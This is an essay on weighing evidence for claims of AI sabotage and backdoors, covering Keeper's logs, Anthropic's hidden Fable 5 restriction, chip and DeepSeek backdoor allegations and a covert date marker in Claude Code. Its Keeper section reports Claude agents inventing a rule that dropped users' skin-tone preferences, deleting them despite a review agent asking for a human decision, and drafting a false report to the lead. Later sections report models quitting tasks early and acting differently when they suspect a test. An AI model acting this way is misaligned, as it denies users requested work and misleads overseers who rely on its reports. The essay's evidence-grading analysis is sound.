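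Astropulse's more specific complaints are more useful as evidence. Anyone with the training code can check whether it leaves out high-resolution examples. MadRobot also reports that he said removing Claude's changes from his other projects made inference (running the finished model) 1.6 times faster. The measurement would be useful if the program produced the same pictures before and after. Even then, programmers can find something to speed up in almost any code on a second pass.

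The evidence that Claude's work made the image model worse is graded low, mainly because two step counts and the names of two assistants are not enough to repeat the test. Publishing the code, the settings and a run in reverse order could raise the grade to medium. Arbus asked Astropulse for his session IDs, which Anthropic could use to look up what happened, and Astropulse answered that he was "collecting a packet". Session IDs don't help outsiders, who need the files themselves.

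### Audits by a rival model

Several users asked Neon to search their code for sabotage by Claude. Astropulse did so and said the search found that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". Jake Kozloski, the head of the matchmaking company Keeper, had Neon audit Keeper's code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' skin-tone preferences and had intentionally sabotaged a model that estimates IQ. Wappy, a developer building software for running AI models, asked Neon to list the "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense" that Claude's Opus models had added, and not to soften the figures. Neon classed 142 of 413 changes, about a third, as "security theater".

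These instructions have the same flaw as a leading question to Claude. A model told to find sabotage will probably report some, because most large programs contain odd limits, leftover checks and slow sections. Neon is also made by Google, a competitor of Anthropic. This matters even if Google didn't train Neon to be unfair to Claude, because a user who has just switched assistants may already expect the new one to find fault with the old.

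An audit can still be valuable for identifying specific places in the code. A programmer can check the statement "This function discards any preference that mentions skin tone" in a minute. The word "intentionally" is an interpretation that nothing in the code can confirm. Wappy's audit also found hard-coded caps on how much text his system could read and write, which later Claude sessions treated as fixed limits. A programmer can check whether those caps exist, whatever Neon called them.

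Youssof Al Toukhi, a mobile game developer, came closest to providing a comparison group, apparently without meaning to. He complained that Claude had treated a draft consultation paper as law, broken ad tracking for 60 per cent of his test players and written 58 such policies into his game. A screenshot from his own audit lists only about 40 of the 58 as coming from AI agents. The others came from his teammates or from defaults that nobody had built yet. So overcautious rules also appeared where no AI had written them.

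A fairer audit would hide who wrote the code and ask the auditor to find "departures from the specification", without mentioning sabotage. It would also include code by people and other models, some of it code that nobody suspects, to measure how often the auditor raises false alarms. Until someone does this, an audit's verdict of sabotage is low-grade evidence of both behaviour and purpose. The Neon audits are also not independent, because a single tendency of Neon's could affect them all.

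### Keeper's logs

Keeper went further than the others and published records. Hours after his first post, Kozloski released four redacted exhibits and a timeline that an engineer had drawn from Claude's work logs, messages on Slack (an office chat service) and the history of the code. Neon wrote the summary. Kozloski's account, as Freedom Bunker relays it, runs as follows:

- 15 October: an engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks that members list, including skin tone.
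- 20 October: Keeper's machine-learning lead wrote that every preference should stay unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later, a helper agent (a separate run of the model that handles part of a job) labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside by default. Half an hour after that, another helper agent added skin tone.
- 22 October: Claude shortened an update for Keeper's leadership, which still mentioned ethnicity but no longer skin tone. It told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later its own review agent wrote that a human should decide, but the agent that was fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway. Claude then reported that it had fixed "two real problems".
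- 19 November: Claude drafted a message to the lead saying that all the preferences were included. Eleven minutes later, it recorded that one in seven of the members in a sample no longer had any usable preferences about looks.
- 20 November: a different AI agent applied the rule in a new task, with the words "skin tone is protected".

Keeper says that about 6.5 per cent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so someone who asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the blue eyes too. Nearly a quarter of the affected members lost traits unrelated to skin tone in this way.

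The evidence that Keeper's program discarded these preferences is medium. According to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, the exhibits include the change to the live program and a unit test (a small automatic check) in which a member's preference disappears. A rule in a program does the same thing every time, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. But the exhibits are redacted, and they come from a company with a motive to blame its supplier rather than its own engineers. Kozloski has invited two people to check the logs and offered to show the logs to independent researchers on a live screen. A published report from one of those researchers would count for more in the grade than any further exhibit from Keeper.

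A separate claim is that Claude wrote the rule contrary to its instructions, and the evidence for this is medium at most. The change lists Claude Opus 5.5 as co-author, but this label is only a line of text and doesn't show who wrote which part. The session logs are better evidence, but outsiders have seen less of them than of the other evidence. The exact instructions also matter, and accounts of them differ. In Freedom Bunker's version, the lead wanted every preference kept unless it hurt accuracy, while in Mint's, the lead asked for members' ethnicities in order to improve accuracy. Some critics also pointed to the words "unless you say yes" in the logs and argued that the engineers had ignored a request for permission. Kozloski says that the line concerned a different question, and that Claude's stated default was to keep what members had written.

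Kozloski's word "silently" implies concealment, which his own records partly contradict. Crémieux, one of the two people he invited, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer on 22 October that "the fix drops those preferences". One line in the summary that accompanied the code for review also mentioned this. Kozloski answered that the company releases about a million lines of code a week and that no human had read every line. That explains why nobody noticed the change, but Claude had still disclosed it. The messages to Keeper's leadership are harder to excuse, since the draft of 19 November was false. I would grade the evidence as medium for the claim that Claude misinformed the lead, and low for the claim that it hid the rule from Keeper.

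The evidence of purpose is low. Nothing in the timeline shows that anyone at Anthropic wanted Keeper's product to fail, and a matchmaking service doesn't compete with Anthropic. The phrase "protected trait" suggests a more ordinary origin, which is training residue. It resembles the language of discrimination law, which would appear many times in a model's training data, and the model could easily have applied a learned caution about race where the user had asked for something else. The evidence for the separate accusation about the IQ model is low on every count, since Kozloski hadn't released the logs for it when Mint reported on the case.

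### Anthropic's explanation

Arbus denied the purpose claim on X on 28 November, writing that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He didn't deny that things had gone wrong, but attributed much of it to "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". He added that Anthropic had seen this in its own work, and also in models without the latest training changes, such as Opus 5.5.

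Overcaution fits the Keeper timeline well. One agent made up a rule, another enforced it, and a third copied it into new work a month later. It also fits Wappy's caps and Al Toukhi's consultation paper. But Arbus wrote after these users had published their complaints, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits known facts. A successful prediction would support his explanation more strongly. If it is right, the trouble should appear as often in accounting software as in AI research, and it should decline when users follow his advice and tell Claude to review and delete the rules it has made for itself.

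He also has an interest in denying the accusation. An innocent company would deny it, and a guilty one very probably would too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Other parts of his post deserve more weight because they hurt Anthropic, especially the admission that its Fable 5 model had hidden limits on some AI research for two days in June. Because of that episode, it is also reasonable to start with higher odds of a hidden restriction than for a company with no such history. Breunig dismissed the confessions but still thought that Anthropic had lost the trust of people who work at the frontier of AI.

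Another innocent explanation is that the model sometimes gives up too early, as Anthropic found in tests reported in its system card for Mythos 5.2. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 per cent of research tests. These were medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research tasks, according to iXBT's Russian-language report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*. In programming tests, the model left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13 per cent of medium and hard sessions, against 4 per cent for the older Fable 5.1. The figures matter to ordinary customers because Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards (thezvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

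At these rates, thousands of users could see a research project stall without any sabotage. But the figures don't rule out sabotage, because a model trained to hold back on AI research would also stop more often in research than in programming. Anthropic limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research abilities and announced this in November, so a disclosed restriction may account for some of the complaints about that model. The evidence for an ordinary fault is that different instructions and changes to the software around the model reduced the early stops, and that Anthropic published the figures itself.

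Keeper's code refers to Opus 5.5. Keeper's agents completed their task, but in the wrong way, so early stopping explains little about that case. Astropulse also complained that finished work was bad. The system card is indirect evidence for both cases.

### Earlier complaints about Claude

Users have correctly noticed problems with Claude before but misjudged the cause. In 2025, developers complained for weeks that Claude wrote faulty code, ignored instructions and reported its changes inaccurately, and some suspected that Anthropic was secretly degrading it. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* reports that the company confirmed bugs in several models, had fixed two of them, in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, and was still investigating Opus 4.1. Anthropic denied lowering quality on purpose and said users' reports had helped it find the problems. Its September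 2025 postmortem attributed the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that delivers the model's answers. This account also comes from Anthropic, but the company admitted the faulty behaviour even though that was what it had most reason to deny.

In spring 2026, users complaining about Claude suspected that Anthropic had weakened it to save money or free computing power for newer models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic said it had changed the default level of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding tool, but denied that motive. The change was deliberate, and Fortune (2026) said the company had made it "quietly". The users were right about the behaviour and had a point about concealment, but the motive remained in dispute.

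Some of the evidence that spring was much better than a screenshot. TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount* reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and published her findings on GitHub. A record that large can show when a change began, unlike an account of one bad afternoon. A benchmark result that went viral in the same weeks compared runs on different sets of tasks, so the apparent drop in performance may have had nothing to do with Claude.

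A vendor that gets many complaints should look for a fault, even if the users' theory is far-fetched. Complaints from people who haven't read each other's posts are the most useful, but such people were hard to find after 24 November 2026. Astropulse, for example, wrote that he had tested his own work because he had seen the posts about sabotage.

### A blinded comparison

Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the pro-technology movement e/acc, asked Anthropic for outside benchmarks or audits showing that Claude does not sabotage machine-learning research. A good test would have to separate sabotage from ordinary weakness, since Claude could do badly at AI research because it is hard.

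The testers would choose pairs of tasks of similar difficulty, one from AI research and one from another field, such as training an image model and writing a weather simulation. Claude and at least two rival models would attempt each task many times, starting every run with a fresh copy of the same files, the same instructions and the same budget. The testers would then remove every sign of which model produced each result, shuffle the results and give them to reviewers. The reviewers would run tests fixed in advance and list each departure from the instructions, noting whether the model had disclosed it. They would count open refusals separately, because a refusal the user can see isn't sabotage.

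In an invented example, Claude succeeds in 70 per cent of the other tasks and 50 per cent of the AI research tasks, while its rivals average 72 and 55 per cent. Claude's success rate drops by 20 points and its rivals' by 17, and that 3-point gap could easily be chance. If Claude fell to 25 per cent on the research tasks while its rivals stayed at 55, the broad behaviour claim would have serious support. The reviewers should also check some programs that a person has deliberately sabotaged. If they miss most of that sabotage, their failure to find any in Claude's work is only weak evidence that there is none.

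The models shouldn't be able to tell that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. The system card gives little idea of how its behaviour changed. Real projects from volunteers would therefore make better tasks than artificial exercises.

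Keeper could run a small version of this test with what it already has. It would restore its code to its 15 October state, give the original instructions to Opus 5.5 and two rival models 20 times each, and count how often the skin-tone preferences disappear. If all three models drop them at about the same rate, the likely cause is a caution that many models share. If only Opus 5.5 drops them, Keeper can repeat the test with preferences about height or hair colour. Dropping only skin tone and ethnicity would point to caution about race, but if the other preferences disappear too, the behaviour would need another explanation. Neither result would show whether anyone at Anthropic intended the behaviour.

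## Official warnings, press reports and company statements

Government agencies seldom publish the tests behind their warnings about chips or chatbots, and some warnings may not be based on any test. Readers therefore usually have nothing to rerun, unlike Keeper, which has the code and can rerun its own test.

A statement without a published technical basis isn't proof that it is true, but it can still be evidence about the product if the speaker would have been less likely to make it had it been false. An intelligence agency may have taken a chip apart in a secret laboratory, or it may only have read press reports, and outsiders can't tell which. On the Admiralty scale, such information gets a 6 ("cannot judge"), however reliable its source.

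Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain product contains a backdoor. With invented figures, five kinds of statement might change that estimate as follows:

| Statement | Chance of it if there is a backdoor | Chance of it if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official warning without a published test | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2% |
| Ban that also has other grounds | 12% | 10% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
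| Press report from anonymous sources | 5% | 1% | 5 | 5% |
| Denial by the accused maker | 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 0.96% |
| Specific admission by the maker | 5% | 0.01% | 500 | 83% |

A maker's admission should raise a reader's confidence in a claim the most, because makers hardly ever admit to a backdoor and even more rarely to one that doesn't exist. A ban should raise it very little if the government would have banned the product anyway, for example over data protection. The speaker's record also matters, so an agency that later published the evidence for its previous warnings deserves a ratio higher than 2 for its next one.

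### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the US chipmaker Nvidia over its H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The CAC wanted Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and hand over relevant documents, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

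Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the two reasons the CAC gave for summoning Nvidia. The CAC said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location features, and that American AI experts, whom it didn't name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". Neither reason concerns the H20 itself, and a company can know how to build a remote switch without having put one in a particular chip.

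The lawmakers' proposal is, if anything, slight evidence against the allegation. Two members of Congress introduced a bill in May 2025 to require high-end chips to have "security mechanisms" against smuggling, and Tang reports that it hadn't advanced since. Legislators have little reason to demand a feature that the chips already have, although they might not know about a secret one. The proposal did give China reasonable grounds to worry about future chips.

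The wording of the Chinese statement also changes in translation. In the Geopolitechs version, Nvidia's chips "have been exposed for having serious security issues", which presents the issues as fact. The English report by the state news agency Xinhua, in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), uses "alleged". Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, was also cautious, speaking in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) of what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks".

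A summons is a demand for answers, and Geopolitechs notes that Chinese law doesn't normally treat it as a penalty. This summons came about two weeks after the US government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. The timing fits both a regulator worried about the chip and a government that wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August, citing anonymous sources, that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work. The report is decent evidence about the notices, because many companies had received one and could contradict it, but it provides no evidence about the chip itself.

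The evidence that the H20 contains a tracking device or a remote switch is low. The CAC published no test, no recording and no description of the part that was supposed to do it. Chinese companies had H20s of their own and could have recorded whether the machines that held them sent unexplained messages. No such recording is publicly known more than a year later. (China has also warned about Claude Code, a program that is much easier to check because it runs on the user's own computer.)

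### What Nvidia denied

Tang quotes Nvidia's first answer, that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them." This rules out a remote off switch but, read strictly, not tracking, since a chip that only reports its location gives nobody control over it. The CAC had also asked about vulnerabilities, which Nvidia's answer doesn't cover.

A few days later, the company published a broader denial, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies its author as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. The words "no spyware" cover most of what the earlier denial left out about tracking. Reber argues mainly from principle. He writes that a built-in switch would be a gift to hackers, and recalls that researchers found serious flaws in the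 Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access. He praises independent validation but doesn't report any results from it.

Nvidia's essay gives good reasons not to build a backdoor, but a company that had built one, perhaps under government pressure, could publish the same essay. A denial is stronger evidence when it is specific enough for others to prove it false. Nvidia could have named an outside laboratory, given it the H20's firmware (the software built into the chip) and let it publish whatever it found.

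### The American order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, signed an order against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. His department (DHS) made it public only on 19 October, so many reports treat it as an October decision. The order requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on its technology, and to remove them from their systems. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But common contract clauses require federal contractors to look for DeepSeek products in their government work and report any within three business days of identifying them, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*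 (2026).

DHS gave several grounds, which IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) and MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* report from the order. They need separate grades:

- DeepSeek sends users' prompts and the model's answers to servers in China and stores user data there. The evidence for this is good, and DeepSeek's own privacy policy said in early 2025 that it kept personal data in China. A disclosed transfer is not a backdoor, though it can still be a good reason not to type government secrets into the app.
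- Chinese law gives the state extensive access to private companies' systems. This is a claim about law, and lawyers can check it without opening the product.
- The DeepSeek app for iPhones has critical vulnerabilities. DHS cites published research for this. A flaw in an app is not a flaw in the model, and it may well be an accident.
- The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", in the words that The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* quotes. The evidence that they do contain malware is low, because DHS names no infected file and no trigger in the passages that these outlets quote. The word "may" would be just as true of most software.

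The DHS order provides almost no evidence of a backdoor, because DHS could have issued it on the first two grounds even if it were certain that the models were clean. The summary "the US banned DeepSeek over malware" is misleading because malware was the weakest ground for the order, not the main one.

Officials can reply that they never claimed to have found a backdoor. DHS wrote that using DeepSeek "could produce actionable intelligence" and "may result" in a transfer of sensitive data. These are claims about risk, and the order is based on a 2018 supply chain security law meant to address risk. The reply is valid within its limits, because a minor precaution can be worth taking even if a leak is unlikely, as with the week's pause from Quill. The order is also more like a customer's decision about what to buy than a ban on the public. As safeguards against excess, agencies can ask for exceptions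 and the secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

The reply works less well for third-party products. An American company can download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own servers, in which case prompts need never reach China and Chinese law gives no access to them. The remaining concerns are possible malware or a planted trigger, and the complaint, which MeriTalk also reports, that the models could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content. DHS may still be right to exclude such products, since agencies can replace them cheaply, but it is then relying on its weakest evidence.

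### No documented backdoor in a Chinese model

American officials have named backdoors among their reasons for restricting Chinese AI. Viola Zhou reported in the news site Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks summarised her article on 5 August in *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026).

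Her finding is narrower than it may sound. "Publicly" excludes anything intelligence agencies know and keep secret. "Major" excludes the thousands of altered copies that strangers upload to model-sharing sites, and "model" excludes the apps. The finding also excludes censorship, which doesn't count as a security backdoor, although it can give a maker control over what users read.

The finding still appears to hold at the end of November 2026. The DeepSeek order, which became public after Zhou's article, would have been an obvious place to name a backdoor, but DHS wrote only that the models "may" contain malware. Outsiders have also found that DeepSeek and Qwen models behave differently on politically sensitive subjects, but this doesn't establish that anyone planted a security backdoor.

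So an official who speaks of backdoors in Chinese models as an established fact has no public evidence for it. The models may still contain backdoors, and how much it matters that none has been found depends on how hard people have looked and whether they would have recognised one. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts the Chinese share of global AI workloads at 30 per cent by the end of 2025, up from 1 per cent a year earlier, and counts over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family. But downloading a model is not the same as searching it for backdoors, and a user who never types the trigger learns nothing about it. The lack of a discovery is therefore much stronger evidence against a crude backdoor that runs all the time than against one in the weights that responds only to a rare trigger.

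It would help to run the same search for documented backdoors in American models. If nobody has documented one there either, the lack of documented cases is no reason to trust one country's models more than the other's.

Critics of bans also dispute that the remaining risk justifies a ban. Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Rest of World that developers can train the censorship out of a released model, and that labels on products built with Chinese models would address the risk. Retraining doesn't help with a secret trigger, because it works best against behaviour that someone has already noticed. Labels would at least let a hospital or a bank decide for itself whether to use such a product.

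### Bloomberg and Supermicro

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. According to the article, Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to motherboards made for Supermicro, a Californian server company. The chips supposedly gave attackers a way into the servers of almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg wrote that 17 people, nearly all of them anonymous, had confirmed the hardware manipulation or other parts of the story.

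If true, this would have been a backdoor in the full sense. But readers couldn't tell how many of the seventeen sources had held an altered motherboard and how many had heard about one at the same briefing. The sources' anonymity was understandable, since officials can go to prison for disclosing secrets, but it also prevented readers from judging anyone's access or motives.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story, and their denials deserve more weight than most. Apple said that it had never found malicious chips in any of its servers and was under no secrecy order, and one of its security executives repeated the denial in a letter to Congress. These statements were more specific than a general assurance about security, and a leaked document could have disproved them and done the company great harm. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre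 both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. This is limited support, because an agency can say so without having checked the companies' statements.

In December 2018, Supermicro told customers that an outside investigations firm had tested a sample of its motherboards, including the type Bloomberg had depicted, and found no malicious hardware. Supermicro had hired the firm, and testing a sample can miss a chip that attackers put only in certain customers' machines. In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 worth of equipment to solder a tiny chip onto a firewall's circuit board and showed that he could take control of the device. His demonstration made the attack more plausible in general, but it isn't evidence about Supermicro's boards, just as Nvidia's "mature" technology isn't evidence about the H20.

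Bloomberg stood by its article and published a second, *The Long Hack*, in February 2021. It drew on interviews with more than 50 people, a few of whom, including a former senior FBI official, gave their names. Supermicro rejected this account too. Only a motherboard that independent laboratories could examine would settle the matter, and neither article led to one.

When a claim concerns hardware, the lack of a public example counts against it more each year. The alleged chips were in servers belonging to almost 30 companies, and many engineers would have liked to be the first to show one. Suppose that, if the story was true, there was an even chance of a chip becoming public within eight years. The fact that none has then halves the odds that the story is true. Some chance remains, because investigators may have seized the boards and classified their findings. The grade for the public evidence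 of altered motherboards is low, and it was already low on the day of publication, when many readers found the story convincing.

### Fable 5's hidden restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and safety tests. One paragraph described a restriction on requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and the limits would "not be visible to the user". For requests about hacking or biology, by contrast, it would visibly hand over to a weaker model.

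Willison (2026) quoted the passage in his blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage lists three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and training a small set of extra weights. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

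Researchers protested within hours. Anthropic had backed down by the next day, according to Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". In a statement that appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them for workarounds, while invisible ones can be narrower and quicker to release, with fewer false alarms. Anthropic promised that from that week on, users would see every switch to the older model, Opus 4.8.

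Anthropic rewrote the passage on 11 June to describe the visible switch, and recorded the change at the front of its *System Card* (2026). A later section still mentions that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and that early prototypes had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Readers can now check the original wording only in copies like Willison's. Three days after the release, The Next Web (2026) wrote that Fable 5 had "quietly" passed such requests to Opus 4.8, although the original card said that it would not switch models for them.

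The restriction came close to being a backdoor. It was deliberate, and it gave Anthropic control over answers without the user's agreement to each change. Anthropic did disclose it on the day of release, but the description was in a 319-page document, and even someone who had read every page couldn't tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

### How much an admission proves

Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have had evidence of the restriction before the card appeared, so the company could have kept quiet. It had no apparent reason to invent a practice that damaged its reputation and then apologise for it. This is why a statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than a denial.

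The grading table works badly for this case. No outsider is known to have run a comparison while the restriction was active, and nobody can run one now, so under a strict reading of the table the evidence is graded low, even though Anthropic itself published the information. The table's criteria are meant to guard against mistaken or dishonest accusers, who aren't a serious worry when a company describes what it did to its own product. A specific official admission deserves an exception, but only for the parts the speaker knew first-hand and had reason to hide. On that basis, there is strong evidence that the restriction existed, that users couldn't see it at work and that Anthropic installed it on purpose.

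Other parts of the same statements served Anthropic's interests, and the admission should not make them more credible. The most quoted is the 0.03 per cent figure, which was Anthropic's forecast of the share that the restriction "will impact". By November, iXBT was reporting it as Anthropic's estimate of what the restriction had affected. Anthropic hasn't published a count from the days when the restriction was in effect.

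Even if the forecast was exactly right, three requests in 10,000 is an average across all customers, so it doesn't show how much any one customer lost. If the affected organisations sent 1 per cent of all requests, the restriction weakened the answers to 3 per cent of theirs, but if they sent 0.1 per cent, it weakened 30 per cent, which would be serious for a research group. The forecast also doesn't measure how much worse those answers were.

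The Next Web reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models on graphics chips. Anthropic's description of the restriction doesn't include that kind of work among its examples. Either the restriction was broader than Anthropic had described, or SemiAnalysis got ordinary bad answers when people were looking for sabotage. Only Anthropic could settle this, by checking its records.

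Anthropic's motive is also uncertain. In the card, Anthropic says it worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. It adds that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. Critics suspected commercial motives, and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research. That exemption fits both explanations, since a company might make it either because it trusted its own safeguards or because it wanted to stay ahead. A company's admission that a restriction was deliberate is strong evidence of intent, but its stated reason is still its own account.

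Outsiders can't confirm that the hidden version is gone. They can see that Fable 5 now announces some switches to another model, as Anthropic promised, but not whether it also weakens other answers without an announcement. Although the apology doesn't replace a test, it makes hidden weakening less likely, because a second discovery would hurt Anthropic far more than the first.

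## Inspecting the software and its network traffic

Outsiders can't see what happens on Anthropic's servers, but part of a coding assistant runs on the user's computer. Anyone can examine that part's code, run it repeatedly and record what it sends. In the summer of 2026, developers who did this found that Claude Code hid a marker in some users' requests, and that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, uploaded users' whole projects, much as the imaginary Quill does.

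### How to inspect a program

An inspection has six steps.

1. Obtain the program from the maker, as an ordinary customer would. A copy from anywhere else may contain code that someone added later.
2. Record its version, signature and hash. The signature shows that the file comes from whoever holds the maker's signing key. The hash is a long number calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash completely, so two testers with the same hash have the same program.
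3. Read the code and look for a passage that would produce the suspected behaviour.
4. Compare versions. If the passage is missing from one release and present in the next, the tester knows when it arrived and can check what the maker announced about that release.
5. Run the program with the suspected condition on, then off, and change nothing else.
6. Capture what the program sends during these runs.

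Commercial software takes patience to read because makers rarely ship code as their engineers wrote it. Claude Code is minified, meaning a tool has removed the spacing and replaced meaningful names with short ones such as "Zup". The logic remains, so a careful reader can still follow it. Grok Build came as machine instructions, which are much harder to read, but such files usually still contain some plain text, including error messages, setting names and the addresses the program contacts.

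A coding assistant encrypts what it sends, so a recording of its traffic shows only where the data goes and how much there is. To see the contents, the tester places a proxy (a program that relays traffic) between the assistant and the internet, and sets the computer to trust the proxy's certificate. The assistant then encrypts its messages for the proxy, which decrypts them, saves a copy, re-encrypts them and sends them to the real server. This method fails if the assistant accepts only its maker's own certificate, a precaution called pinning.

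It is best to inspect both the code and the network traffic. The code can reveal what a program would do under a condition that the tester would never have tried, such as a distant time zone. But a passage in the code may never run, or the maker's server may have switched it off. A recording of the traffic shows what left the machine, but only during the tester's runs.

### The marker in Claude Code

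*Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) includes code from version 2.1.196 of Claude Code, the file's hash, and the details of Anthropic's signature. The Reddit user LegitMichel777 reported the same function at about the same time, and accounts differ on who was first.

Claude Code includes a sentence with the current date in the text it sends to the model. Depending on three factors, the function that writes this sentence could change its punctuation in ways that hardly anyone would notice.

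The first condition for changing the date was a custom address. Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL can direct them elsewhere, such as to a company's internal gateway or to a reseller who passes them on. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's own address, the function left the date unchanged.

Otherwise, it compared the host name, the part of the address that identifies the server, with two lists. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries on the list of domains, including large Chinese companies, such as Baidu and ByteDance, and services that appear to route or resell access to Claude. One entry is "cn", which matches every host name under China's national domain. The other list has 11 keywords, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot", that point to Chinese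 AI developers and their services.

Finally, the function checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi. It then wrote the date in one of eight ways:

| Host name | Apostrophe (Unicode number) | Any other time zone | Shanghai or Urumqi |
|---|---|---|---|
| On neither list | ' (U+0027) | Today's date is 2026-06-30 | Today's date is 2026/06/30 |
| Matches a domain | ’ (U+2019) | Today’s date is 2026-06-30 | Today’s date is 2026/06/30 |
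| Contains a keyword | ʼ (U+02BC) | Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30 | Todayʼs date is 2026/06/30 |
| Both | ʹ (U+02B9) | Todayʹs date is 2026-06-30 | Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30 |

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, so a computer can distinguish apostrophes that look alike to a person. Four apostrophes and two date separators make eight combinations, or three bits of information. One of the eight, the plain apostrophe with hyphens, is also what every user with Anthropic's normal address sends. The marker contains only the host name's category, not the host name.

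This is a covert channel, a way of hiding information in something that appears to carry none. Anthropic probably chose the date because a reseller can block a separate telemetry message without consequence, but has to pass on the text of the request for the model to work. The company had also scrambled the two lists so that a simple text search of the program wouldn't find them. The scrambling combines each character with the number 91, and anyone who finds that number can undo it.

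### Who reproduced the finding

Schmalbach compared neighbouring releases. Version 2.1.90 simply inserted the date. Version 2.1.91 called the new function instead, and the function was still there in 2.1.196. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026), Anthropic released 2.1.91 on 2 April and didn't mention the check in the release notes.

Knowing when code was added helps to rule out explanations for it. In Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026), the security researcher Pieter Arntz suggested that the US government's 12 June decision to suspend foreigners' access to the models may have prompted the marker. But the marker had already been in the program for ten weeks by that date.

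Schmalbach also ran the function on its own with the condition off and on. It wrote the ordinary date when the custom address was missing, and again when the setting contained Anthropic's own address. With an address from the domain list, one that contained "deepseek", and a "deepseek" address under "cn" on a computer set to Shanghai time, it produced three different markers, as the code predicted. (He advertises his own coding service on the same page, but anyone can repeat the comparison.)

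The security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the behaviour in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026). Khan wrote that the finding was "verified true in every material particular".

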